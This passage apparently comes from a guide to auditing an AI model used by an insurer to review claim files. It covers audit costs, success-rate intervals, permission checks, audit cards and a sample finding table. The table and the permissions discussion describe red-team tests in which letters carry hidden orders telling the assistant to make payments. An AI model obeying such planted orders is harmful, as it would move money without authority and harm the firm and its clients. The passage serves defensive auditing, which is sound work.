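The 1,776 tuning runs cost an average of $3 each, or $5,328 in total. The final runs cost $1.50 each at the default settings and $5 at the new ones, or $650 in total, and the letters add about $50. Thirty days of staff time at $600 a day cost $18,000. The audit costs about $24,000 in all, a quarter of it in model fees. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit of a developer costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Those audits cover far more, and a customer can't replace them by testing its own product.

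The insurer can use the same figures to decide whether to use the new settings. Suppose it receives 400 long files a month and one in twenty contains a contradiction. The new settings cost an extra $3.50 per file, or $1,400 a month, and find about five more contradictions, at roughly $270 each. Because the gain is uncertain, the cost per extra contradiction could be anywhere from $190 to $470. These figures exclude the time handlers would spend on false alarms, which the audit didn't measure because every test file contained a contradiction.

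A broker with twelve employees may not have an engineer to spare or 400 suitable files. The International Network says that evaluators with few resources may have to prioritise, but it leaves open which steps they should keep and whether a version of a test that uses less computing power counts as good practice.

An audit should start by checking permissions, which was the cheapest step in the example and revealed the most dangerous problem. A small firm can do this by asking whoever runs its accounts to list what the assistant's login can read, change and send, and then trying one forbidden action in a safe copy.

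After that, testing the assistant on 30 tasks at the supplier's recommended high settings can be informative. If it solves 20, the interval for its true success rate runs from 49% to 81%, which is too wide for a budget forecast but enough to refute the belief that it can't do the work. If it solves none, its true rate at those settings is probably below 9.5%. A firm that does no tuning doesn't need to divide its tasks, so all 30 can count towards the result. At $5 a run, the model fees are $150.

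Customers of the same product also share a scaffold, and often a system prompt, so the vendor or a trade association could run the expensive elicitation once and publish the settings and results. Each customer would still have to check its own permissions and test the product on a few of its own files, since those differ between firms.

Some firms can reasonably stop early. If the assistant can only read one folder of public brochures and a person checks everything it writes, a three-week audit would cost more than most of the mistakes it could prevent. Brundage and colleagues reason similarly about their assurance levels, accepting less assurance where an error in the audit would do less harm.

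### Writing the finding

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard set of facts to publish with an audit. These include who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limitations of the results.

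One study scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. The scores measure how much the reports disclosed, not how good the tests were. But if a report leaves out the access and the budget, readers can't tell whether evaluators who "found no evidence" did a month of skilled work or spent an afternoon on the tests.

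An audit card also includes *obsolescence criteria*, the changes after which readers should no longer rely on the result. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have a finding lapse automatically when one of its assumptions fails, because an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

The insurer's finding might look like this, again with invented figures.

| | Contradictions in long files | Unauthorised payments |
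|---|---|---|
| What the auditors showed | The assistant found the known contradiction in 68 of 100 unseen files (95% interval 58–76%). At its default settings it found 42 (33–52%). | The service account could make payments. The assistant obeyed none of 100 hidden orders to pay (upper bound 2.95%). After IT removed the permission, the system rejected a test payment. |
| Under which limits | One model version, with safeguards on. Four million tokens, a search tool and medium effort. One run per file. Two auditors, three weeks, black-box access. | Letters by two employees without specialist training, in a copy of the system. A search for passwords in the folders that the assistant can open. |
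| What they did not test | Contradictions that handlers had missed. Files without any. Retrained or helpful-only versions of the model. | Orders hidden in images. Skilled attackers. Letters that distort a summary. |
| What triggers a retest | A new model version. A change to the prompt, tools, limits or safeguards. A new kind of claim. | A new tool, connector or data source. Any change to the account's permissions. |

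The finding should disclose that the auditors work for the insurer. It should not include the sentence "The assistant cannot make payments", because that was false when the audit began and is now true only of one account with its current permissions.

Each trigger needs a named person who will notice the change. The vendor can announce a new model version, but only the IT department will know that somebody has given the account access to the archive.
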